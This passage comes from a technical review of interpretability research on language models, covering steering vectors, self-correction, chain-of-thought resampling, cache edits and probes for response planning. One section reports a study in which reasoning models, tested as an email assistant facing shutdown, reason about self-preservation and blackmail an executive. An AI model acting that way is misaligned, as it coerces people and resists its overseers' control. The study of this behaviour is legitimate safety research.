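McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the text alone could trigger a restart. They took responses in which the steered model had corrected itself, copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of each into a fresh run as the start of the answer, and let the model continue without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of these corrections succeeded, compared with roughly half under steering.

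In the fresh run, the model computes every hidden state from the question and the copied text, so the only trace of the steering is the words it produced. Off-topic text after a question is therefore enough to trigger the restart, and explaining it doesn't require an internal signal that something has tampered with the model. The lower success rate under steering suggests that steering mainly hinders the restart.

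The control shows that the model does not need to carry its intention forward in the hidden states of the off-topic passage. It does not show that the model derives its task from scratch, because the fresh run also rebuilds the hidden states at the question, and later tokens may read a ready-made representation of the task from there. In the terms used for couplets, the question could act as a stored constraint or as input to a recomputed plan, and the model would return to the topic in either case.

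Staying on topic after the restart is a separate matter, because the steering continues. Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful corrections, using a simpler relevance score:

| Text scored, all under steering | Relevance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with no prefix | 8.7 | – |
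| Continuation of an on-topic prefix as long as the corrected passage | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| The model's own text after correcting itself | 54.5 | 45.8 |

The on-topic prefix helped a lot, but the model's own correction was associated with 2.1 times the improvement. Ordinary on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the gain. McKenzie and colleagues suggest three explanations for the rest. The wording of a correction may be a stronger cue than a neutral passage on the same subject, in which case the text would carry the effect. The act of correcting may instead engage other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the steering as information about what to suppress.

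Selection probably also explains part of the gap. A response counted as a successful correction only if its last attempt scored higher than its first. The model's own corrected passages had passed this test, but the continuations of the matched prefixes didn't have to. Generating several new continuations from just after each correction and scoring all of them would remove this advantage.

### Twenty-six features that contribute to restarts

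Internal activity affects how often the model restarts. McKenzie and colleagues paired questions with either their own answers or answers to other questions, and found 26 features that distinguished matched pairs from mismatched ones. When they set these features to zero while steering Llama-3.3-70B, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as relevant as before.

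Deleting random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a correction rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. On 20 new questions from other subject areas, deleting the 26 features cut successful corrections by 30% to 45%, so the features probably matter beyond the prompts used to find them.

The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages that led to a restart as in responses without one. That fits a process that compares the answer with the question, but only about half the features are more active on mismatched answers. The other half are more active on matched ones, and some features seem more related to a text's structure than to its topic. Three quarters of restarts also still occurred after the features were deleted. Other components may do the same job, or some may offset the loss, as with the name-copying heads.

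Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it drifted off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, much as before, so the model tried to correct itself more often but not more effectively. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had the same result. It is evidently easier to get a model to write "wait, that's not right" than to get it to return to the task while the intervention continues.

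These experiments disturb the topic of an answer, but the question that defines the topic remains in the prompt. A planned rhyme word differs because the prompt contains the sound but not the word. Jacopin's newline edits in Gemma 2 2B are the closest case in verse. They left the rhyme largely intact, but there was probably no plan at the newline to replace.

### Deleting a step from written reasoning

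Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which allows a more direct test. A researcher can delete a sentence from the chain of thought, let the model continue from that point, and check whether the same idea comes back. The deletion removes the words and every hidden state at their positions, so the model cannot read the idea from the deleted sentence.

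Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. At each sentence, they generated 100 new continuations. To measure whether one sentence leads to another, they compared how often the later sentence appeared when the earlier one was present and when the model had written something different in its place:

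$$P(\text{later sentence}\mid\text{original kept})-P(\text{later sentence}\mid\text{original replaced})$$

A result near zero means the later sentence appears about equally often either way. That sentence might be a calculation the problem requires regardless of what the model wrote before.

This helps to explain why two measures of how much a sentence in the reasoning matters give different results. When Bogdan and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, calculations affected the answer most. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more when the model was allowed to finish. The model can often redo a missing calculation if it keeps reasoning, but it has no chance to when it must answer immediately.

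They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the predictions in later sentences changed. This comes closer to testing whether the model looks back at an earlier step. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention leaves the text in between unchanged, whereas resampling lets the model rewrite it.

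### How many deletions does it take?

Deleting a sentence once is a poor test of its importance if the idea reappears later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure a sentence's "resilience". They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence's position. Resilience is the number of rounds before no close match appears.

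Macar and colleagues applied this to four reasoning models, with at least 32 billion parameters, in a test scenario that tempts a model into blackmail. The model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sorted the sentences by function.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as one declaring survival the main goal, disappeared after about one to four rounds and had the lowest resilience in all four models. In a March 2026 presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues reported higher resilience for sentences that form a plan or identify something to use as leverage.

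Resilience also affected estimates of how much each kind of sentence influences the decision. After a single deletion, all kinds looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues then kept only the continuations in which the deleted idea never returned. In these, removing a statement about self-preservation still barely changed the outcome, but removing a plan changed it more. The single deletion had hidden this difference because the model could write the plan again, just as other parts of a network can compensate for a deleted neuron and hide its importance.

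If a plan returns after the sentence stating it is deleted, the model had another source for it. The model may have derived the plan again from the emails. Earlier sentences may also have led to it, since a remark that the executive is vulnerable could lead the model to blackmail. Or the hidden states at those earlier positions could contain the plan before the model first writes it down, in which case the returning sentence would come from a stored plan. Resampling cannot distinguish these possibilities because it keeps all the earlier text, and therefore the hidden states computed from it.

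The scores also depend on how common an idea is. If a model writes many similar sentences about its plan, deleting one will usually leave a close match later in the text, whether or not the model has restored the deleted sentence. The frequency of such sentences after an unrelated deletion would give a baseline for the score.

### Inserted steps that the model overrides

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed an alternative. Some were handwritten or borrowed from other reasoning, and others were sentences the same model had produced when resampled at that point. In the blackmail scenario, 62% to 65% of the handwritten or borrowed sentences changed the plan in the next 128 characters, close to the 67% for the model's own. Yet the handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final decision, while some of the model's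 own sentences eliminated blackmail.

Much of the change caused by a sentence the model didn't write seems to fade later in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the model ignoring or overwriting text it would not have written itself. This pattern may not be general. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no local effect 9% of the time, the lowest rate, while the model's own sentences had none 32% of the time, the highest rate.

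Later studies mostly measure whether the final answer recovers, which is a less specific measure than whether a deleted step returns. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning of nine models at five points, using problems that all nine had solved. In some runs, they replaced a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated train of thought. In others, they added a wrong step or a made-up fact.

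The models usually still reached the right answer after their reasoning was disrupted, though smaller models did worse and early disruptions did more harm. Recovery often came with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its content removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. So recovery depends on both the problem and the wording of the earlier text.

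Evidence on the timing of disruptions supports the same conclusion. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports how often models recovered from distracting reasoning placed at different points in their own reasoning. One 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 71.5% of cases when the distraction came at the start and 94% when it came a fifth of the way through. For another, the rate rose from 44% to 66%. The problem was in the context each time, so the model's own earlier steps probably explain the difference. Those steps would matter less if the models simply worked everything out again from the problem.

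A right answer can also survive the loss of a step because other steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a single important step often left the answer intact, even with the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Replacing the step with filler had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the steps.

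The content a model restores after a deletion can also be wrong. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes two attempts at competition problems in which the model kept the first three quarters of its solution and rewrote the rest. It returned to the same core reasoning and answer in the correct solution, and continued with similar mistakes in the flawed one. Two examples cannot establish how common this is, but a plan derived only from the problem might have avoided the mistake, and the text that the model kept seems to have led it back.

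## How can one brief edit shape a long response?

An instruction at the start of a prompt can govern a whole response. For example, a model asked once to be polite usually stays polite to the end. When researchers steer a model, however, they usually add the steering vector at every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu tested whether a short edit at the start could have the same lasting effect as an instruction.

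### Steering one token instead of every token

All the edits began at the last token of the prompt. The shortest covered only that token, so steering ended before the model had written anything. A slightly longer edit also covered the first four tokens of the response, and full steering continued to the end of the response. The four models came from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

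Three of the five tasks were to make a model refuse harmful requests, respond positively to negative text, and respond politely to impolite text. The other two concerned the format of the answer to a mathematics problem. For each task, Zhu and Zhu built a mean-difference vector, then chose a layer and strength using 50 examples that they left out of the final evaluation. They picked the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered score for general ability. That score was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the format tasks.

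Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less. When the researchers steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusing, continuing past the first few tokens added a modest number of refusals and lowered the MMLU-Pro score further. Strengthening full steering also added few refusals, and it lowered accuracy substantially. Across the five tasks in that model, steering five tokens gave more control than steering one but preserved less ability, and full steering gave the most control in several settings.

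The comparison may slightly underestimate full steering. When adding a vector, the researchers tried only four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. The best strength could easily lie between two of these. Missing it probably affects full steering more, because the effects of full steering build up from token to token.

In one example, the researchers steered the last token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, and the model's response opened with "Sorry" and continued as a refusal. That first word could explain the rest, since a model that has just apologised will usually go on to refuse. Refusals are therefore weak evidence that the edit has any lasting effect inside the model.

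### An effect that appears after the reasoning

The format tasks are more informative because the behaviour comes at the end of the response. Zhu and Zhu used 50 mathematics problems to build the vectors, 50 to choose the settings and 400 for the evaluation. Each vector was the average difference in the last prompt token's state with and without a format instruction. In the evaluation, the vector replaced the instruction.

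Both tasks required the response to end with a line reading "The answer is" followed by the answer, in a LaTeX box for one task and in plain text for the other. A judge model accepted a response only if this was its last line. Responses could run to 4,096 tokens, so an edit to one prompt token had to influence a line that might come hundreds or thousands of tokens later. Edits to one or five tokens still controlled the format, often with better accuracy than full steering.

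The plain-text task is harder than the boxed one because models tend to box mathematical answers. Prompting did well on the boxed format, but steering controlled the plain format better. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction is less effective when it conflicts with the format a model tends to use.

A single opening word like "Sorry" can't easily explain these results, but the text the model has already written might. A model steered towards plain text may use less mathematical markup from its first line and then continue in the same style. It might also mention the required format early. A simple first check would be to count the markup before the final line in steered and unsteered reasoning.

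### How an edited token can stand in for an instruction

Zhu and Zhu also worked out when editing an existing token gives an attention head the same output as adding an instruction token. Suppose the head gives the last prompt token a weight of 1 before normalisation and would give the instruction token a weight of 3. The edited token can replace both if its weight becomes 4 and its value becomes one quarter of its original value plus three quarters of the instruction token's value. Such an edit exists if some direction changes the head's score for the token without changing the token's value.

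This result holds for one head and one later token, with all other hidden states fixed. In OLMo 3 7B, the match became less accurate as the instruction grew longer. The result therefore shows how one edited token could have the effect of a short instruction in one head, but not that the two are equivalent across the whole model.

The exchange rate between duration and strength given earlier comes from a similar calculation. If each position's share of attention, *a*ᵢ, stays fixed, adding λ**r** at every position in *S* changes the head's output by the left side below. Adding β**r** at position *j* alone changes it by the right side:

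$$\lambda\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Big)W_V\mathbf r=\beta\,a_j\,W_V\mathbf r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta^{*}=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j}$$

*W*ᵥ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a value. For example, if four positions receive 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 of the attention, for a total of 0.40, then steering only the first requires a strength of 0.40/0.05 = 8 to match steering all four at a strength of 1.

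The table shows how quickly the match fails when the vector also changes the keys. It gives the amount of *W*ᵥ**r** that the head adds to its output, where *c* is the change in a position's pre-softmax attention score per unit of strength.

| *c* | Four positions at strength 1 | One position at strength 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| +0.1 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| −0.1 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

An edit's small effect on the keys hardly matters when the edit is spread across positions, but it can double or halve the intended change when the edit is made at a single position, because the attention score then changes by eight times as much.

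The formula also assumes that both edits start from the same hidden states and that the same later token, in the same state, attends to them. These assumptions fail during generation because full steering also changes the state of the attending token, and later layers build on all of these changes. The strength needed to match full steering differs between heads, and it changes from token to token because the number of steered tokens grows with the response. One fixed strength can therefore match full steering only roughly.

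Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 positions at a strength of 0.1 with steering one position at various strengths. If all 128 positions received equal attention, the predicted matching strength, β*, would be 12.8. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output over 100 examples. They still chose strengths for the behavioural tests by trial and error, because an edit that closely matched full steering might also reproduce its damage.

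### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues compared their cache edit, which can affect the response only through later tokens' attention to the cache, with adding a vector at every generated token. The cache edit gave higher accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons across six models and four benchmarks.

It also made responses 1.8 to 4 times as long on average. Llama 3.1 8B's responses, for instance, grew from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 when it was asked to think step by step. Longer reasoning did not always help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points, and two of the six did slightly worse than without steering.

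The opening words may also explain much of the edit's effect on the response. In one example, the unsteered model began "The correct answer is D" and then justified its choice, while the steered model began "To understand how" and reasoned towards an answer. In either case, the model could continue in the same way based on its opening words, without further influence from the cache.

Belitsky and colleagues also tried to transfer five styles of reasoning to a model with 360 million parameters, using 20 questions. The edit produced numbered steps or chains of cause and effect in 95% of responses and analogies in 90%. All the analogies opened with "Just like". Only 15% of responses followed a style that labels each premise and inference in square brackets. Many of the failures opened with a bracketed phrase and then lost the structure. In those responses, the edit started the style, but neither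 the edited cache nor the bracketed phrase could sustain it.

### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues trained their prompt-only vectors to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a response. The best arrangement they found applied the vectors to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. On a benchmark that scores the concept, relevance and fluency together, these vectors scored higher in all three models tested than vectors trained for use at every token.

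The difference was much larger for steering's effect on arithmetic. The table gives accuracy on a small version of GSM8K and the combined steering score, out of 2, on the same prompts. The prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, and the results are for the training method that worked best on the main benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, every token steered | Accuracy, four tokens steered | Steering score, every token | Steering score, four tokens |
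|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 4.2% | 66.8% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 6.9% | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Steering only four tokens did far less damage, though even the largest model lost 18 points. With these long prompts, this brief edit was also much worse at steering the two Gemma models than steering every token was. It did better in Qwen2.5 32B, mainly because steering every token kept lowering the quality of the text.

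Bao and colleagues say that vectors made for full steering can't be reused unchanged on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Yet Zhu and Zhu got good results from ordinary mean-difference vectors at one token. They chose a new strength for each duration, which removes part of the difficulty. Their tasks may also be easier for a brief edit. Whether a model refuses, and what tone it takes, are probably determined near the start of a response anyway, whereas a model wouldn't normally keep mentioning a bridge.

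### Letting the steering fade

A third approach starts strongly and weakens as the model writes. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, adopted it because steering with a constant feature often made models repeat a single word. The strength at step *t* is

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

where α is the starting strength, and ω and *k* control how quickly it falls. For mathematics problems, Xie started Gemma 2 2B at 600 and let the strength fall to about 1 over eight or nine tokens. With ω = 1 and *k* = 3, for example, the first five strengths would be 600, 75, 22, 9 and 5. The first step alone would receive 83% of all the strength ever applied, so a schedule this steep is close to a one-token edit. It reliably produced step-by-step solutions, and Xie found that it behaved much like adding a guiding word to the prompt.

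Zhu and Zhu tested a schedule that fades far more slowly, with 37% of its starting strength left after 128 tokens. They also tested a linear schedule and two that adjust the strength to the model's current state. In OLMo 3 7B, several of these schedules gave more control than a brief edit, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. Fading may help mainly by ending the steering before it does much harm. If so, stopping after a few tokens is a simpler way to do that.

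### Where brief edits fall short

Brief edits are easier to override. When Bao and colleagues added requests to the prompt to avoid the concept they were steering towards, full steering at full strength resisted the requests best. A persistent edit continues to act after the model has read the request, whereas a brief one competes with the request through attention. However, the brief edit balanced resistance and accuracy better than full steering at 80% or 50% strength.

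Written instructions can also be stronger than an edit to the cache. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports steering code style by changing the cached values, but not the keys, in the middle layers. The edit scored 1.93 to 2.47, while the same guidance written in the prompt scored 3.67 to 3.80. The test used only 15 coding tasks, and leaving the keys unchanged may have weakened the edit because it didn't increase the model's attention to the edited positions.

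None of these studies tests a task that requires the model to change its behaviour several times. A brief edit might set one format for the end of a response but fail to keep a tone through several changes of subject. Zhu and Zhu say the next step is to test longer responses and tasks that need control at several stages.

### A lasting state or the written words?

Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a lasting internal state or the written text carries the effect. In a transformer, a lasting state would have to be stored in the key-value cache. The edited keys and values at the last prompt token stay there, and later tokens may attend to them directly or to copies made at tokens in between.

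A crossed test could separate them by combining steered and unsteered text with edited and clean caches. For the plain-text format, it would start with two responses to the same problem, one written after the brief edit and one written without it. The researcher would cut both off just before the final line, then let the model finish under four conditions:

| Written reasoning | Cache | If a lasting state carries the effect | If the text carries the effect |
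|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Clean | Usual format | Usual format |
| Steered | Clean | Usual format | Plain text |
| Unsteered | Edited | Plain text | Usual format |
| Steered | Edited | Plain text | Plain text |

The researcher gets steered text with a clean cache by feeding the prompt and the steered reasoning into the unedited model. The model computes the new cache from the tokens alone, so the cache doesn't contain the edit.

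To create the opposite combination, the researcher repeats the edit at the last prompt token and then feeds in the unsteered reasoning one token at a time, ignoring what the model would have written. Each new cache entry is computed from both the unsteered words and the edited prompt token. The saved cache from the steered run can't be attached to the unsteered reasoning because most of its entries belong to different words.

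The steered text and the edited cache could well both contribute. If the plain format appeared in 5% of responses with neither influence, 40% with the steered text alone, 15% with the edited cache alone and 80% with both, the text would matter more, but the two would also reinforce each other. Some of this reinforcement could be an artefact, since a model may follow text less readily when the text does not fit its hidden states. Comparing pairs of responses that begin with the same words would help isolate the cache's effect, because any difference in the model's predictions over those words must come from the cache.

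A further condition could show where the lasting state is stored. Halfway through the reasoning, the researcher would restore the original keys and values at the last prompt token without changing any later entries. If the format persisted with the unsteered text, later entries must hold a copy of the information. If it disappeared, the model was probably still reading the information from the edited token.

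### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to have run the full crossed test on a brief edit. The closest is *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which steered a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to stop second-guessing its reasoning. Vitenko applied the steering vector at every paragraph break, where the model would otherwise often start the next paragraph with a word like "Wait".

Vitenko ran each of 789 steered responses, about 1.9 million tokens in total, through the model twice with the words unchanged, once repeating the edits and once leaving them out. The edits typically made the token directly after an edited break 793 times as likely. They could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For 99.1% of those tokens, the probability changed by no more than about a fifth, and the typical ratio of the probabilities with and without the edits was 1.00.

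Comparing the steered text with and without the edited cache suggests that the edit shapes the response mainly through the text. Dozens of edits in a single response barely changed the predictions between breaks. But the remaining 0.9% comes to about 22 tokens per response, and the reasoning could have gone differently at a few of them. The edit also entered about 70% of the way through the layers, so later tokens could attend to it only in the last quarter of the layers. An edit in a lower layer might have a larger effect.

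The test also doesn't separate the effects of fresh and earlier edits at paragraph breaks, the points that matter most for this behaviour. At each break, the steered run received a fresh edit and had the earlier ones in its cache, while the other run had neither. Leaving out only the fresh edit would show whether the earlier ones still discouraged the model from writing "Wait".

The earlier experiment that copied off-topic answers into a fresh run also combined steered text with a clean cache, and the text was again enough to trigger a correction. The opposite combination, a steered cache with unsteered text, has been tried only over short distances. In couplets, an edit at the end of the first line changed later predictions even when the second line's words stayed the same, so hidden states can carry an effect across at least a few words.

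The plain-text format task would be the best one for running both halves together, because the behaviour comes late, a judge can score it easily, and the steering stops before the first word. The researcher would need to exclude responses whose reasoning already mentions the format, because the steered text would then contain the instruction.

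## Is the plan for a whole response made at the start or remade along the way?

Before a model writes its first word, probes can often use its hidden states to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the order of its topics and its final answer. The model may make a plan at the start and follow it to the end. It may also recompute these properties as it writes, or determine them only when it reaches the relevant part of the response.

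A probe's accurate predictions don't show whether the plan is made at the start or remade along the way, because the probe can pick up information that the model never uses or rely on clues such as the type of question. Edits therefore provide stronger evidence.

### Six properties that probes can predict

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the prompt's hidden states in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The probes predicted six properties of the upcoming response.

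| Property | Task | Layers where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | Middle |
| Choice of animal | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | Late |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Late |
| Whether the answer is correct | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | All but the first few |
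| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | Discuss the claim, then agree or disagree | All but the first few |

All six kinds of probe beat chance, even when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Response length and the choice of animal were also easier to predict in the larger models of a family.

Some of these responses are hardly long enough to need a plan. The story task asks for a single sentence, and the multiple-choice task asks for a one-sentence explanation before the answer. The two properties that concern correctness may not involve a plan, because a probe could predict them from how difficult the question is for the model.

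### Why accuracy dips in the middle

Dong and colleagues followed two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, as the model wrote. Prediction accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview of its response and then concentrates on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer as context accumulates.

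The dip may come from the probes. Dong and colleagues reused existing probes instead of training new ones for each point in the response. If the model represents "fox" along one direction at the end of the prompt and along another halfway through the sentence, an old probe will miss it there. Training new probes at each point would show whether the information had really become harder to read.

Even a real dip would be weak evidence about whether the model stores its plan. When the model names the animal, it could read a plan directly from the end of the prompt, whatever the states in between contain. The same dip would appear if the model dropped its first idea and chose again later. The final rise is also unsurprising, because the last measurement for the animal comes just before its name, when the model is about to predict it.

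### Replacing the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an edit. They took 1,000 story openings and kept those for which the model chose one of its four most common animals. In Llama 3 8B, probes on the last prompt token scored 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.25. Qwen3 8B and 32B came close to 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

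They then paired each prompt with one that led to a different animal and, at every layer, replaced the last prompt token's hidden states with those from the other prompt. In every model tested, the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases, and the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10%. If the edit had only made the model pick at random among the other three common animals, about a third of the changes would still have produced the other prompt's animal, so these results are little evidence that the edit transferred a particular animal. The edit worked best in Llama 3 8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also studied.

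In most cases, then, the model does not rely on the last prompt token to choose the animal, although a probe can predict the choice from that token. The choice could be stored at earlier tokens, which the edit did not change. The model could also choose the animal only when it reaches the noun, based on the story opening, which was still in place.

Hanna and Ameisen think planning is unlikely in this task because the words before the animal rarely indicate which animal is coming. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but a cat could also be small and curious. This is a good argument against backward planning but a weaker one against forward planning, since a model could select the fox early and still write words that suit any animal.

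### What a paragraph break contains

In a longer response, a model could make a new plan at natural breaks, such as those between paragraphs. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues tested how much information the hidden states at a paragraph break in Llama 3.2 3B contain about the next paragraph. One method moves the states into an otherwise empty prompt and has the model continue from there. The other uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector that a separate model decodes into text. They compared each result with the paragraph the model had originally written.

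| Source of the new text | Similarity to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states moved into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the original paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states decoded into text | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The hidden states provide about as much information about the upcoming text as seeing its next five tokens would, or up to ten on some measures. The opening of a paragraph often reveals its subject, and a model can predict much of the rest from that, so this result doesn't mean the model has planned exactly that many words. In one example, the original paragraph was about migraine triggers, the decoded text was about managing migraines, and the text the model generated from the moved states was about sleep.

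Moving the states is a causal test, but a limited one. It shows that the states are enough to start a related paragraph when the model has no other context. In the original response, the model could also use the prompt and everything it had written so far.

Evidence for a plan beyond the next paragraph is weak. The researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the newline after the prompt. About 54% of the decoded outlines were at least in a related field, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with the real outline. When the real outline was about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoded one was about small dinosaurs. The prompts also named the subject of each piece, so a match in subject needn't reflect a plan.

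The evidence on timing comes from Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers used because Llama 3 merges a full stop and the following paragraph break into one token. Across 20 pairs of topics, text generated from states before the break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it.

The method makes such a jump more likely. If states from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain are put into an empty prompt, the model would naturally continue writing about blockchain, even if it had already planned a next paragraph about Mayan architecture.

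A follow-up experiment partly avoids this problem. When Pochinkov and colleagues inserted a break five tokens before the real one, similarity to the second topic was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the real break. The results varied a lot, but they suggest that the model can often turn to the next topic as soon as a break appears. If so, the earlier context had already determined that topic, either through a stored plan or through instructions that the model rereads at the break.

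### How far ahead does early computation matter?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much the computation before the first output token has in common with later computation. They trained small models for the purpose, compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes, and calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes *A* and *B*:

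$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other.

In a model trained on an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of numbered points, it stayed comparatively high along the path. On short paths, it was higher for the second missing point than for the first, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

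However, the prompt includes the network that determines which paths are correct, so the early states would be informative about the path whether or not the model had chosen one. They also shared more information with a second correct path that the model didn't take than with an incorrect path, so they don't record only the chosen path.

For ordinary web text, the researchers found that the state that determines the next token shared the most information with the last 16 tokens and the upper layers. Most of that information came from the final position alone, but the state also shared some with earlier text.

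Early computation could still matter a lot. Attention may already have copied its results to the final position, so the information appears to originate there. Without edits, the measurements can't show where it came from.

### Forecasting a length and keeping count

A model could control the length of a response by fixing it at the start, or by keeping count and comparing the count with a target. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B for both kinds of information in *LARFT*, a study of training models to keep to a requested length. Probes could predict the final length from about layer 10 upwards at the first generated token, and from as early as layer 2 at the last generated token.

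Only the first result is a forecast, because by the last token the text is already written and the model needs only a rough estimate of its position in the sequence. Even the forecast may be simple, since the training instructions each specified a length, from 10 to 4,000 words. If the probing prompts did the same, the probe could have picked up the requested number. Zhang and colleagues tested no tokens in between, so their results can't show whether the model updates its forecast as it writes.

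Another of their experiments suggests that a model can learn to count words without using the count to control length. They trained models only to state how many words a text contains. This barely changed how well the models kept to a requested length. One model's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and another's from 46.0 to 46.8. When the researchers then rewarded the models for meeting length targets, those already trained to count did about 4 points better than those that weren't.

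Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. When they asked models to estimate an answer's length before writing it, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. The models may be unable to report information they have. But the probes also had an advantage, because they had learned from many examples how long each model's answers usually run.

Neither study edited a forecast. Inserting 50 extra words halfway through a response could test whether a model keeps a running word count or follows a fixed outline. A model that keeps count should shorten the rest by about 50 words, while one that follows a fixed outline should exceed the planned length.

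### Steering how long a model reasons

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, applied linear probes to a reasoning model's hidden states at the marker that opens its reasoning. The probes predicted the length of the reasoning in tokens with a correlation above 0.8. The researchers also edited the information they found.

Sheng and colleagues then subtracted the average state for the easiest mathematics problems from the average for each harder level. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction at every level and were longer for harder problems. Adding the average of these vectors usually lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning. The table shows the effect in two models on graduate-level science questions.

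| Strength | 14B model: reasoning tokens | 32B model: reasoning tokens | 32B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 886 | 266 | 17.4% |
| −0.1 | 3,910 | 1,613 | 19.1% |
| 0 | 6,366 | 5,881 | 55.8% |
| +0.1 | 5,927 | 6,810 | 59.8% |
| +0.2 | 5,137 | 7,274 | 54.3% |

In the 14B model, adding the vector shortened the reasoning as well, so the vector doesn't reliably control length. It may represent difficulty, which is usually associated with longer reasoning.

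Sheng and colleagues took the vector from the opening marker but applied it at every layer and every position. This persistent edit can work without a stored plan. They found that adding the vector lowers the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Suppose a model has no plan and simply ends its reasoning at each token with probability *h*. Its average length is then

$$E[\text{length}]=\frac{1}{h}$$

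If *h*, the chance that the model ends its reasoning at any given token, is 1 in 6,000, the average length is 6,000 tokens. Lowering the end marker's score by 0.4 at every token multiplies *h* by about *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 0.67, and raises the average to about 9,000 tokens, even though the model never represented a length.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the change in the marker's score results from planning. As evidence, they report that multiplying the score by a constant made the models unstable. With a factor of 0.8, a 1.5B model generated about 16,000 tokens on average, close to the limit, and answered almost nothing correctly. But multiplying the score is a much cruder change than the one the vector causes, so this result doesn't show that the vector acts through a plan. Adding the vector only at the opening marker would be a better test.

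### Answers that exist before the reasoning

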